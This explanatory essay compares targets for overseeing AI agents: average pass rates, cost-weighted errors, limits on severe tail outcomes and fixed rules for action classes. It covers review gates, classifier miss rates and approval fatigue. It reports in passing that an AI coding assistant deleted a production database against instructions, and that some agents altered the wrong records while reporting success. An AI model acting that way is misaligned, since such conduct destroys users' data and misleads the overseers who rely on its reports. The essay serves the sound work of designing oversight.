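# Average pass rates and limits on severe outcomes as targets for overseeing AI agents

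## Agent actions, review and two kinds of safety target

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. A busy agent can take hundreds of actions in a day, far more than anyone will check carefully, so whoever oversees it needs a target for what the checking should achieve. One kind of target is to keep the average rate of mistakes low. The other is to limit the rare actions that cause severe or permanent harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites one such case, in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The two targets compete for reviewers' time, because hours spent on common small errors can't be spent looking for rare large ones.

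### What an agent does, and where someone can check it

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent as working in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. In its example, an agent handling receipts from a business trip transcribes each photo, pulls out the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the expense through a company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again. Each use of a tool is a "tool call", the usual unit for counting actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on a sample of just under a million tool calls.

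A review gate holds an action proposed by an agent until a reviewer, either a person or an automated classifier, allows or blocks it. In the simplest version, the user sets each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, a user might let an agent read a calendar freely but require approval for every invitation it sends.

Gates on coding agents sort actions more finely than that. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the gate in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, skip review. Edits to files inside the user's project also skip it, because version control lets the user inspect them later. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier that is itself a language model. The classifier first applies a fast yes-or-no filter that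 leans towards blocking, then re-examines only the flagged actions in a slower pass with written reasoning. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software hands the decision to a person. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that only a small share of agent actions need its classifier.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command. Such a gate should block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own machine.

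Acceptance comes after the agent has finished the whole task. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI framework for deciding when an agent is fit to deploy, uses hospital audits as its running example. The agent gets a patient's record and a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It returns a verdict, the evidence for it and a stated confidence. If the confidence is above a threshold, the hospital accepts the verdict; otherwise, a clinician reviews it. A higher threshold takes more clinician time and, if the agent's more confident verdicts are more often correct, lets fewer wrong verdicts through.

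Reviewing only the final output suits an audit, where the output is a document that nobody has acted on yet. It works poorly for an agent that makes changes as it goes. If the agent deleted a database table at step three of forty, rejecting its final report would not restore the table.

Reviewers at either point make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is a dangerous action that the reviewer allows. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless action that the reviewer blocks or escalates. For a given reviewer, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Anthropic's launch figures for its classifier show the size of this tradeoff. The fast filter on its own blocked 8.5% of a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 6.6% of a small set of real dangerous ones. Adding the slower pass cut false alarms to 0.4%, or from 850 interruptions to about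 40 in that sample, but raised misses to 17%. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much damage the extra misses do, which these percentages don't measure.

### Pass rate, loss and tail

The pass rate is the share of tasks or actions that a judge marks correct, and the error rate is one minus the pass rate. Both rates count every failure the same.

Suppose a company runs two agents, one that formats files and one that deletes them, and each fails on 1% of its tasks. A formatting failure leaves a file in the wrong format, which someone can fix in a few minutes for about $10. A deletion failure wipes a file that has no backup, and rebuilding its contents costs $50,000. Both agents still have the same 99% pass rate. Rabanser and colleagues criticize agent benchmarks in general on these grounds, because average success rates do not distinguish a benign formatting error from the deletion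 of files.

To separate the two agents, the company has to express the harm as a number, called the loss. The loss distribution lists every possible loss with its probability. For the formatter, that is $0 with probability 99% and $10 with probability 1%. The mean, or expected loss, is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. It is 10 cents a task for the formatter and $500 a task for the deleter. The tail is the worst small fraction of outcomes, and the size of that fraction is a choice. If it is set at 1% of tasks, the formatter's tail is all $10 repairs and the deleter's is all $50,000 losses.

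So far, the same agent is worse by both the mean and the tail. The two measures rank the agents differently once the bad failure becomes rare enough. Suppose engineers improve the deleter until it wipes a file only once in 500,000 tasks and otherwise makes no mistakes.

| Agent | Pass rate | Mean loss per task | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatter, fails once in 100 tasks | 99% | $0.10 | $10 |
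| Deleter, fails once in 100 tasks | 99% | $500 | $50,000 |
| Improved deleter, fails once in 500,000 tasks | 99.9998% | $0.10 | $50,000 |

The improved deleter has a higher pass rate than the formatter and the same mean loss, but its worst outcome is still 5,000 times larger. A user with a few hundred tasks will probably never see a deletion, while a company that runs a million tasks a month should expect about two a month.

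Risk analysts debated this question long before AI agents existed. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They object to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates an unlikely disaster with a likely nuisance, "clearly not the same thing at all". Instead, they order the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities starting from the worst, which gives a curve showing the chance of losing at least any given amount. They regard the whole curve as the risk and the mean as one number taken from it. They add that damage often comes in several kinds, such as lives and property, which a single scale of loss combines.

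The formula is still used. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's safety by multiplying the probability that it breaks a rule by the average severity when it does. They credit the idea to Kaplan and Garrick, even though that 1981 paper argues against multiplying the two. But they keep the safety score out of their overall reliability average because averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophe in the other 1%, a concern similar to Kaplan and Garrick's. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, but the definition does not specify how to combine them.

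### Rare, severe and irreversible

People who worry about dangerous agent actions tend to confuse three properties: rarity, severity and irreversibility. Rarity is how often something happens, and severity is how much harm it does. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect with acceptable effort and expense. An action can have any one of these properties without the other two, but people may confuse them because some actions, such as deleting a company's only copy of its customer database, have all three.

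A rare action may be neither severe nor irreversible. For example, an agent might, once in 100,000 tasks, write a summary in Portuguese for a user who wanted English, and the user would then ask again.

A severe action can be common and reversible. For example, an agent might release new code for an online shop and break the checkout. At a firm that releases code many times a day, bad releases happen regularly, and one command restores the previous version. The sales lost in the meantime may still be large. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agent actions by how far someone can undo them and treats severity as a separate question. It makes the general point that an action that can be compensated for later can do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

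Some irreversible actions carry little risk. An agent cannot unsend a meeting reminder that somebody has read, but when Anthropic had Claude rate clusters of real agent actions for risk on a scale from 1 to 10, automatic meeting reminders averaged only 1.7. The same study estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, and its example was an email to a customer. The 0.8% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often agents cause severe harm.

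Scales and legal tests often merge the properties. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible action confined to the user's own workspace and 10 is company-wide and irreversible. Neither the reminder nor the broken checkout has an obvious place on that scale. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is "serious and irreversible", whereas harm to property or the environment need only be serious.

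The legal scholar Cass Sunstein kept the two apart in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), on environmental law and risk regulation, because they call for different precautions. Where a harm is irreversible and regulators do not yet know its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. Where catastrophe is possible, they should guard against the worst case. For an agent, the first precaution might be a pause or a backup before the action, and the second a cap on how much any single action can touch. (Those translations are loose, but the difference carries over.)

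Whether an action can be reversed also depends more on the circumstances than on the command. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible when no compensating action exists or when the cost of one is prohibitive, and that cost varies between workplaces. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the party restoring it must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A backup provides the record but doesn't help with the third condition. For example, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that reverting a local file does not retract a release.

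Undoing an agent's edit can do damage even when the undo works. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and a second person then edit a different paragraph, before restoring the saved copy of the file. This erased the second person's work in all four test files.

### Why nobody can check everything

A person who spends two minutes checking each action would need more than 33 hours to review 1,000 of an agent's actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that for each decision the overseer has to keep track of the agent's plan, current state and past actions. People respond to this load by paying less attention, which researchers call approval fatigue.

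Anthropic reports that Claude Code's permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and that users approve 97% of the prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The approval rate is limited evidence of that, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Other evidence also suggests that people don't closely review every action. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One explanation the company offers is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* adds that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions run for hours or in parallel.

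A user can save reviewers effort by approving a whole plan at the start, or a classifier can make the routine decisions. Even so, the number of actions that reviewers can check carefully in a given period, the review budget, is limited. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and its overseers can examine only 50 properly, they have to choose which 50. The safety target determines that choice, even if its author didn't intend it to, because it defines which mistakes are worth finding.

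### Four positions on the target

Four answers are in play.

- Aim at the average pass rate. The overseer sets a minimum share of work that must be correct and looks for the cheapest review that reaches it; Chatrath and colleagues define reliability this way, with every failure counted alike.
- Weight each error by its cost. The overseer puts a price on each kind of miss and false alarm and tries to minimise the expected loss, so that one deletion can outweigh thousands of formatting slips.
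- Limit the tail of the loss distribution. The overseer caps the probability of a stated severe event, or caps a measure of the worst outcomes such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), and accepts some cost to the average in return.
- Fix rules for whole classes of action. The overseer blocks certain actions, or always sends them to a person, whatever the measured error rate; Waghmare and Sufi's most irreversible class carries the default policy "Never autonomous".

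## The case for a target on the average pass rate

The average pass rate is attractive mainly because a company can measure it before putting an agent to work. If judges mark 375 randomly chosen tasks and find 85% of them correct, the true rate is very probably within four percentage points of that. The margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on how many tasks the agent will later do. A few hundred tasks therefore give about as good an estimate for ten million tasks as for ten thousand, provided the later tasks resemble the ones in the sample.

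An average pass rate is also easy to use. A team can choose its review settings on one set of cases and check them on another. A buyer can compare rival agents on the same test and write a pass rate into the contract. Judges need to agree only on whether the work was right, not on the dollar cost of a deleted file or a missed diagnosis.

Supporters of a target on the average pass rate argue that buyers can measure and enforce it, so it will do more to improve agents than a target on a better-chosen number that buyers can only guess at. They can hold this view and still think some mistakes are worse than others.

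### From a pass rate to a review policy

READY, Scale AI's deployment framework, turns this idea into a procedure. It starts with a test that uses the record of each run to score it 1 for success or 0 for failure. In the hospital audits that Chatrath and colleagues use as their example, a run succeeds if the agent's verdict matches a reference verdict. The verdict can be yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", so an agent succeeds if it correctly reports that the hospital record can't settle the question.

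Reliability is the chance that a randomly chosen case ends in success, which is the expected value when each success scores 1 and each failure scores 0. It measures the agent and its reviewers together, because a case also counts as a success when a clinician corrects the agent's mistake.

Clinicians review only the verdicts whose stated confidence falls below a threshold, τ. Reliability at that threshold is

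R(τ) = c(τ) × a(τ) + (1 − c(τ)) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted, a is the success rate among accepted cases and h is the success rate of human review. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent, for example, the hospital would accept 70.4% of verdicts, of which about 83.7% were correct. If clinicians get 90% of the remaining cases right, reliability is 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90, or 85.6%.

READY then looks for the threshold that minimises operating cost while keeping R(τ) at or above a target, Y. The agent runs on every case before anyone decides whether to review it, so the cost of running the agent is fixed. If each review costs the same, the cheapest policy is the one with the fewest reviews.

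The team can try every threshold on one set of saved runs because the decision comes after the agent has finished. This does not work when a reviewer steps in halfway through a task, because the agent would then do something different. READY's mathematics covers such cases, but each policy needs new runs or a simulation, and Chatrath and colleagues have not yet tested any of these cases.

The last step is to freeze the threshold and test it on cases that played no part in choosing it, because a threshold that looks best on one set of cases probably looks a little better than it is. The policy qualifies only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval clears the target. Chatrath and colleagues also aimed five points above the target when choosing each threshold. With this margin, 95% of policies across a range of targets passed the held-out test, compared with 46% without it.

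### Sixteen agents and 750 audits

The cases come from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which applies each of 25 audit questions to 30 patients in a database of de-identified hospital records. The READY study ran 16 agents on all 750 cases. It chose the thresholds on a random half of the cases and tested them on the other half, with a target of 76%.

| Agent | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Qualifies at 76%? |
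|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | Yes |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | Yes |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

(The accuracies come from the half used to choose thresholds, the other figures from the half used to test them.)

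Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 would look tied on a leaderboard, but in a hospital that audits 1,000 records, GPT-5.4 would send clinicians 392 cases and Sonnet 5 would send 296. Sonnet 5's stated confidence is a better guide to whether its verdicts are correct. Given one correct and one incorrect verdict at random, its confidence is higher for the correct one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. This is good evidence for Chatrath and colleagues' main point, that a buyer can't tell from accuracy alone how much checking an agent will need.

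The exact review shares are less reliable, because an agent that reports only a few different confidence values allows only a few thresholds. Gemini-3.1-Pro reported five values, and none of them met the requirement unless everything was reviewed. Qwen-3.7-Plus is as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and ranks its own verdicts better, but it needed nearly twice as much review because its nearest available threshold overshot the target by 11 points. For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing agents over a range of targets.

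GLM-5.2 was among the most accurate agents and needed the least review. Its estimated reliability was just above 76%, but it did not qualify because, with 375 cases, the true figure could still have been 73%. A company that looked only at the point estimate would have deployed it.

The 90% success rate for clinicians is an assumption, since nobody reviewed the escalated cases. No mixture of agent and reviewer in this study could be more reliable than the reviewer, so the assumption also caps the overall success rate at 90%. If clinicians succeed only 80% of the time, the share of cases needing review, averaged over all agents and targets, rises from 53% to 76%. Chatrath and colleagues report the minimum reviewer success rate each policy needs to qualify, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5's policy and 80.5% for GPT-5.4's. A hospital could check its own clinicians against those figures, but it would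 have to do so on escalated cases, which are likely to be harder than average.

Even a plain right-or-wrong judgment took work to establish. Three AI models, each given detailed rules that clinicians had checked, voted on the reference verdict for each of the 750 cases. All three agreed on 556 cases, and they split two to one on 183. Clinicians decided the other 11 and checked a sample of the rest. Two of the voting models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, were also among the 16 being tested.

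An average pass rate also depends on the mix of cases. According to Chatrath and colleagues' benchmark paper, the team deliberately balanced the sample between likely yes, no and indeterminate cases, and nobody should read it as an estimate of what hospitals see. The READY paper, however, describes the mix of verdicts in the audits as the natural one. The mix matters because, on the test half, the agents' "yes" verdicts were right 85.6% of the time and their "no" verdicts 65.7%. A hospital with a different mix could see a different pass rate from the same agent, so it would need to draw its own sample.

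### Succeeding every time

A pass rate from single attempts doesn't show whether the agent would pass the same task again. Suppose two agents each pass half of all runs. A steady agent always passes the same half of its tasks and fails the rest, while an erratic agent has an even chance on every task. If each task is run eight times, the steady agent passes 50% of the tasks in all eight runs, and the erratic agent only 0.4%. The steady agent is far easier to oversee because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

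*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, introduced a measure of this called pass^k (read "pass hat k"). It is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k from all n. By contrast, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which suits a programmer who can discard bad attempts but not a bank whose agent has already moved the money. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early result in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks but on only 25% when it had to succeed all eight times.

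In the more recent *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, 20 times each and checked the state of the company's database afterwards. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of single runs and completed 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. For Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%.

If every run were independent and every task equally hard, pass^k would be the single-run rate raised to the power k. For Opus 5 that would be 0.03%. Its actual pass^k is far higher, so most of its failures must fall on tasks that it fails repeatedly. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives the same formula but warns that real runs often depart from it. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the single-run rate to separate consistency from skill. Applied to the 20-run figures, this ratio is 0.71 for Opus 5 and 0.31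 for Kimi-K3, although the two models differ by only nine points in accuracy.

A buyer can therefore ask for consistency without giving up the average as a target. But pass^k is an average over tasks, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that pass^k does not show how consistency changes on individual tasks, so gains on some can hide losses on others.

### How factories set an acceptable defect rate

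Manufacturers faced the same shortage of inspectors long ago. According to CQE Academy's training guide *Acceptance Sampling*, acceptance sampling grew out of wartime munitions production. Testing every bullet was too expensive, and some tests destroyed the bullet, so inspectors tested a sample and judged the whole batch by it.

The current international standard is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO 2859-1, 2026). Its central number is the acceptance quality limit (AQL), called the "acceptable quality level" in the 1989 edition. ISO explains it as the highest average percentage of defective items that a buyer considers acceptable. An inspector draws a random sample from a batch, called a lot, and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items. For example, if an inspector samples 200 items and accepts the lot when five or fewer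 are defective, a lot with 1% defective items would pass about 98% of the time, and a lot with 5% defective about 6% of the time.

The method is meant to control the supplier's long-run average, so it allows some bad lots through. ISO's 1999 edition describes the purpose as maintaining that average "through the economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance". A run of poor results triggers stricter inspection, and if the supplier still doesn't improve, the buyer stops accepting lots on the basis of samples. Consistently good results lead to lighter inspection. The parties can write the AQL into their contract, though ISO cautions that this gives the supplier no right to ship items it knows to be defective.

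A company could treat the tasks an agent finishes in a week as a lot and apply the same rules. The analogy has two main weaknesses. First, ISO's tables are based on the assumption that defects occur independently, but one misunderstanding can make an agent repeat the same error in every similar task. Second, a lot should come from conditions that are as uniform as practicable, and a new version of the underlying model changes those conditions abruptly. To deal with updates, READY requires a new evaluation after any material change to the agent or its tools.

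Factories also set different limits for different kinds of defect. ISO suggests sorting defects into classes by seriousness, with a very small AQL for the most serious class and larger ones for the classes below it. The inspection guide QCAdvisor uses the trade names critical, major and minor. On a toy car, a scratch might be minor, a loose wheel major and an exposed sharp point critical. The inspector can look for all three in the same sample but allows a different number of each.

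For critical defects, the standard lets the buyer inspect every item in the lot instead of a sample, and refuse the whole lot after finding one such defect. The 2026 edition keeps that clause. So the industry that has used targets on the average the longest also has a separate rule for failures that those targets should not govern.

### When every failure counts the same

The main objection to the average pass rate is that a binary test gives every failure the same weight. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure "treats every unsuccessful execution as the same binary event". In their audits, clearing a patient who did develop kidney injury counts as one failure, and so does filing a case under "lack of data" when it belonged under "medically ambiguous". The threshold worsens this problem because it sends clinicians the agent's least certain verdicts, regardless of how much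 harm an error would do.

The business tasks show the same problem with agents that can change records. Li and colleagues sorted failed runs by what went wrong. In some, the agent gathered the right information but never issued the refund or made the update. In others, it made a change that left the records wrong, such as altering the wrong customer's record, and might still report success. A customer who is owed a refund will usually complain, but the altered record may go unnoticed for months. Wrong changes accounted for 2% of failures by Claude Opus 5 and 28% of failures by o3-pro, an older OpenAI model. Neither the pass rate nor pass^k would reflect that difference.

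One reply is that the success test can include severity. READY allows this, and Chatrath and colleagues tried a version in which a correct verdict counts as a failure if the agent broke one of the rules for conducting the audit, such as a ban on a particular shortcut. About 22% of runs had such a defect. Under the stricter test, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53% to 70%, and two Gemini models went from needing review on about 38% of cases to needing it on all of them.

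But a stricter test helps only by catching harm that the old test missed. Every failure still counts equally, so for a single deleted database to disqualify an agent, a company would have to require a pass rate so high that a single formatting error would also disqualify the agent.

The better reply is to limit severe failures separately, as factories do with critical defects. Alongside the reliability target, READY lets an organisation set a maximum probability for a stated severe event, or cap a measure of the worst outcomes such as CVaR. The limit is optional, and the hospital study did not use it. Chatrath and colleagues chose every threshold on reliability and cost alone, and reported no measure of how harmful the wrong verdicts were. The figures of 29.6% and 39.2% are therefore the amount of review needed to reach a target average, and a hospital can't tell from them how many serious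 misses would remain.

Adding the limit would also make the target more complicated. Someone would have to name an event in advance to cap it, while using CVaR would require someone to put a number on how much worse a missed kidney injury is than a misfiled chart.

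## The case for weighting each error by its cost

Supporters of cost weighting would assign a cost to every error, from a misfiled chart to a missed kidney injury. They agree that a pass rate hides severe failures, but they blame the equal weights, not the averaging. If each failure is weighted by its cost, one $50,000 deletion counts as much as 5,000 formatting errors at $10 each. They conclude that severe outcomes need no separate limit, because the average already includes their full cost.

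Costs also put harm and reviewers' time in the same unit. A hospital that aims for 76% reliability needs some basis for choosing that figure, and the pass rate doesn't show whether 70% or 90% would be better. Overseers who minimise the expected total of losses and review costs don't have to choose such a figure. They stop checking when one more check would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

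### When a check is worth its cost

The rule for a single action needs four quantities: the probability p that the action is a harmful error, the chance d that a reviewer would catch the error, the loss L if it goes through, and the cost c of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the overseer pays c and the error still gets through with probability 1 − d, so the expected total is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The review is worth doing when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

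p × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. A misread letter in a paragraph may do no harm, but a misplaced decimal point can turn 1,250 into 12,500. Weather forecasters have long used a simpler version, the cost-loss model, to decide when a forecast justifies paying for protection. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies that model to AI answers. If an answer has a 30% chance of being faulty, a review is worth doing when it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%.

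Take the agents that format and delete files, and suppose that a review costs $1 of somebody's time and catches 80% of errors.

| Action | Chance of error | Loss | Average loss prevented by a review | Worth $1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting a file | 1 in 100 | $10 | $0.08 | No |
| Deletion by the original agent | 1 in 100 | $50,000 | $400 | Yes |
| Deletion by the improved agent | 1 in 500,000 | $50,000 | $0.08 | No |

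At these prices, a formatting job is worth checking only if the chance of an error is above 12.5%, and a deletion only if it is above 1 in 40,000. The improved deleter therefore goes unchecked, even though one of its errors would still destroy a $50,000 file. Supporters of cost weighting accept this result because reviewing 500,000 of its deletions would cost $500,000 and prevent, on average, $40,000 of losses.

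The rule uses the probability that the specific action is an error, given what the overseer knows about it. An agent that almost never deletes the wrong thing might still have a 1-in-50 chance of doing so when a user vaguely asks it to "clean up old branches". If the loss is again $50,000, checking that action prevents $800 of losses on average.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) states the rule in terms of confidence. If the person who takes over is always right, the agent should hand over a decision whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of an error. The threshold is 90% for a formatting job and 99.998% for a deletion. Using a single confidence threshold for all cases, as in READY's hospital study, therefore minimizes expected cost only if all errors cost the same.

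The high threshold makes the rule sensitive to overconfidence. If an agent overstates its chance of being right by one percentage point, the threshold effectively drops by one point. For formatting, it falls from 90% to 89%, which hardly matters. For deletions, it falls to just under 99%. The agent would then accept a 1% chance of destroying the file, an expected loss of $500, to avoid a $1 review.

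Reviewers also block harmless actions, and they have limited time. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) handles the first problem by adding the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes to the cost of the review. If reviewers can take only k cases, they minimize the expected cost by taking the k with the highest expected net savings, leaving out any with a negative saving. A review may also cost more than the reviewer's wage because it delays other work, and *Queue & AI* (2026) counts that delay as a congestion cost.

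An error in one action can also spoil the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm per unreviewed action rise with the share of actions left unreviewed. If errors did not spread and all actions were identical, the lowest-cost policy would be to review everything or nothing. When errors do spread, an overseer should review about a fifth of actions if the initial harm per action is about a third of the review cost, and almost all of them if it is 80% of that cost. These shares depend on the assumed rate at which errors spread, but they show that ignoring the spread can lead to too little review.

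### A safety score that is also an average

Rabanser and colleagues apply a form of cost weighting to real agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, is a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, which was cut to 26 tasks after an audit found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The team also reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and changed data formats.

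The results feed twelve metrics, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose steadily. Safety has two metrics. Compliance is the share of runs in which the agent broke no rule, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity. The harm metric is one minus the average severity of the runs that did break a rule. Together they give

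safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (expected severity of a violation)

A run without a violation has zero severity, so the product is the average severity over all runs. The safety score is therefore one minus an expected loss.

Safety was left out of the overall reliability score so that averaging wouldn't hide rare catastrophes. Reporting it separately prevents good consistency from masking poor safety, but the safety score is itself an average, so many safe runs can still hide a catastrophe. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of its runs and behaves safely in the rest would score 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of its runs.

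Similarly, among an earlier set of 13 agents in Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the agent with the third-best safety score (0.98) had the most severe violations on average (0.75). It ranked high because it broke a rule in only about 3% of runs.

Supporters of cost weighting can answer that the problem is the choice of weights. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read the record of each run and scored every error from 0 to 10. The team then converted scores from 1.5 to 5.5 into a weight of 0.25, scores up to 8 into 0.5, and anything higher into 1. GPT-4o's instructions put wrong outputs in the lowest band, exposed personal data in the middle one, and data loss or a compromised system in the highest. One destroyed database therefore counts as much as two leaks of personal data or four wrong answers. In the file example, the ratio between the worst error and the mildest was 5,000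 to 1. If a catastrophe counted 5,000 times as much as a minor violation, the two agents that tie at 0.99 would differ in expected loss by a factor of 1,250.

The compressed scale also affects how to read the main safety findings. Newer models break rules much less often, and the most common violation is a wrong charge or refund. On the airline tasks, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a violation rate of 64% for a 2024 model, and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 6.4% for one released two years later. The average severity of a violation fell only from 0.70 to 0.60. The safety score therefore rose from 0.55 to 0.96 almost entirely because violations became rarer, but a buyer who saw only the score might assume they had also become much milder.

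Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but both of those averages are above the weight for the middle band. Neither average is precise. With 26 tasks and five runs of each, GPT-5.5's average would be based on fewer than ten violations, and the team lists using a model as judge among the study's limitations.

### Reducing a risk to one number

Kaplan and Garrick object to the product that Rabanser and colleagues credit to them, but they do explain how to reduce a risk curve to a single number. The analyst chooses a utility function, which sets how bad each size of loss is, and takes its expected value. The analyst can then rank any two options, but "at the cost of a great loss of information". Kaplan and Garrick wonder whether it would be better to show people the curves for both options and ask whether the safer one is worth the extra money.

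Kaplan and Garrick also reject the idea that a risk can be acceptable in isolation. They argue that a rational person compares the costs, benefits and risks of all the options and accepts the risk that comes with the best one. Supporters of cost weighting reason in much the same way. Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as probability times damage, but they are only cautious about using expected values in decisions and do not rule them out. Engineering courses make the same distinction. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* presents probability times damage as an expected value and Kaplan and Garrick's set of scenarios as the more general definition.

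A utility function lets the average reflect a dislike of large losses. For example, a company might regard one $50,000 loss as five times as bad as 5,000 losses of $10. The formatter and the improved deleter both average 10 cents a task in dollars, but with this weighting the formatter would stay at 10 cents and the deleter would rise to 50. This is the strongest form of cost weighting because it can favour the agent with the smaller worst case without a separate limit on severe losses, though people may disagree about how much extra weight large losses should get.

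### When people disagree about the price

There is no standard set of weights for agent errors. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the field's main problems and treat standard severity classes as future work. The choice of weights can determine which oversight policy comes out best. When Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, set the cost of the worst misses at 50 times that of a false alarm, escalating almost everything became the lowest-cost policy.

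Some conclusions hold across a wide range of cost ratios. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) compared ordinary prompting with an added controller that decides when to escalate, using five models and 320 test cases, 100 of which required escalation. With the controller, the models missed 12% to 24% of those 100 cases. All five did better with the controller at every cost ratio from 3:1 upwards, but at 20:1 all five had negative scores even with it, meaning that their errors outweighed the benefits on the study's scale. A hospital could therefore choose the better design without settling on a ratio, but it would need one to decide whether to use that design at all.

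People who disagree about the size of a loss can also often agree on whether to review an action, because the overseer only needs to know whether the loss is above the break-even point. If an action has a 1% chance of error, and a review costs $1 and catches 80% of errors, any loss above $125 justifies a review. Someone who values the loss from a deletion at $5,000 and someone who values it at $5 million would both review it. If the chance of error is 1 in 500,000, the break-even loss rises to $625,000, and the same two people would disagree. This reply therefore works well for common errors but poorly for rare, severe ones.

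Supporters of cost weighting can add that an overseer who refuses to put a price on a deleted file still acts as if it had one. Leaving those rare deletions unchecked treats each file as if it were worth less than $625,000. Writing the number down at least lets others challenge it.

### When one loss ends the enterprise

The usual defence of averages, that good months make up for bad ones, fails if a bad month can close the company. Suppose an agent saves a company $10,000 a month, but each month brings a 0.1% chance of an error that costs $5 million. The expected loss is $5,000 a month, so on average the agent is worth running. But if the company has only $1 million, the error would bankrupt it. Among 1,000 such companies, about 113 would close within ten years, even if the survivors' savings kept the average positive.

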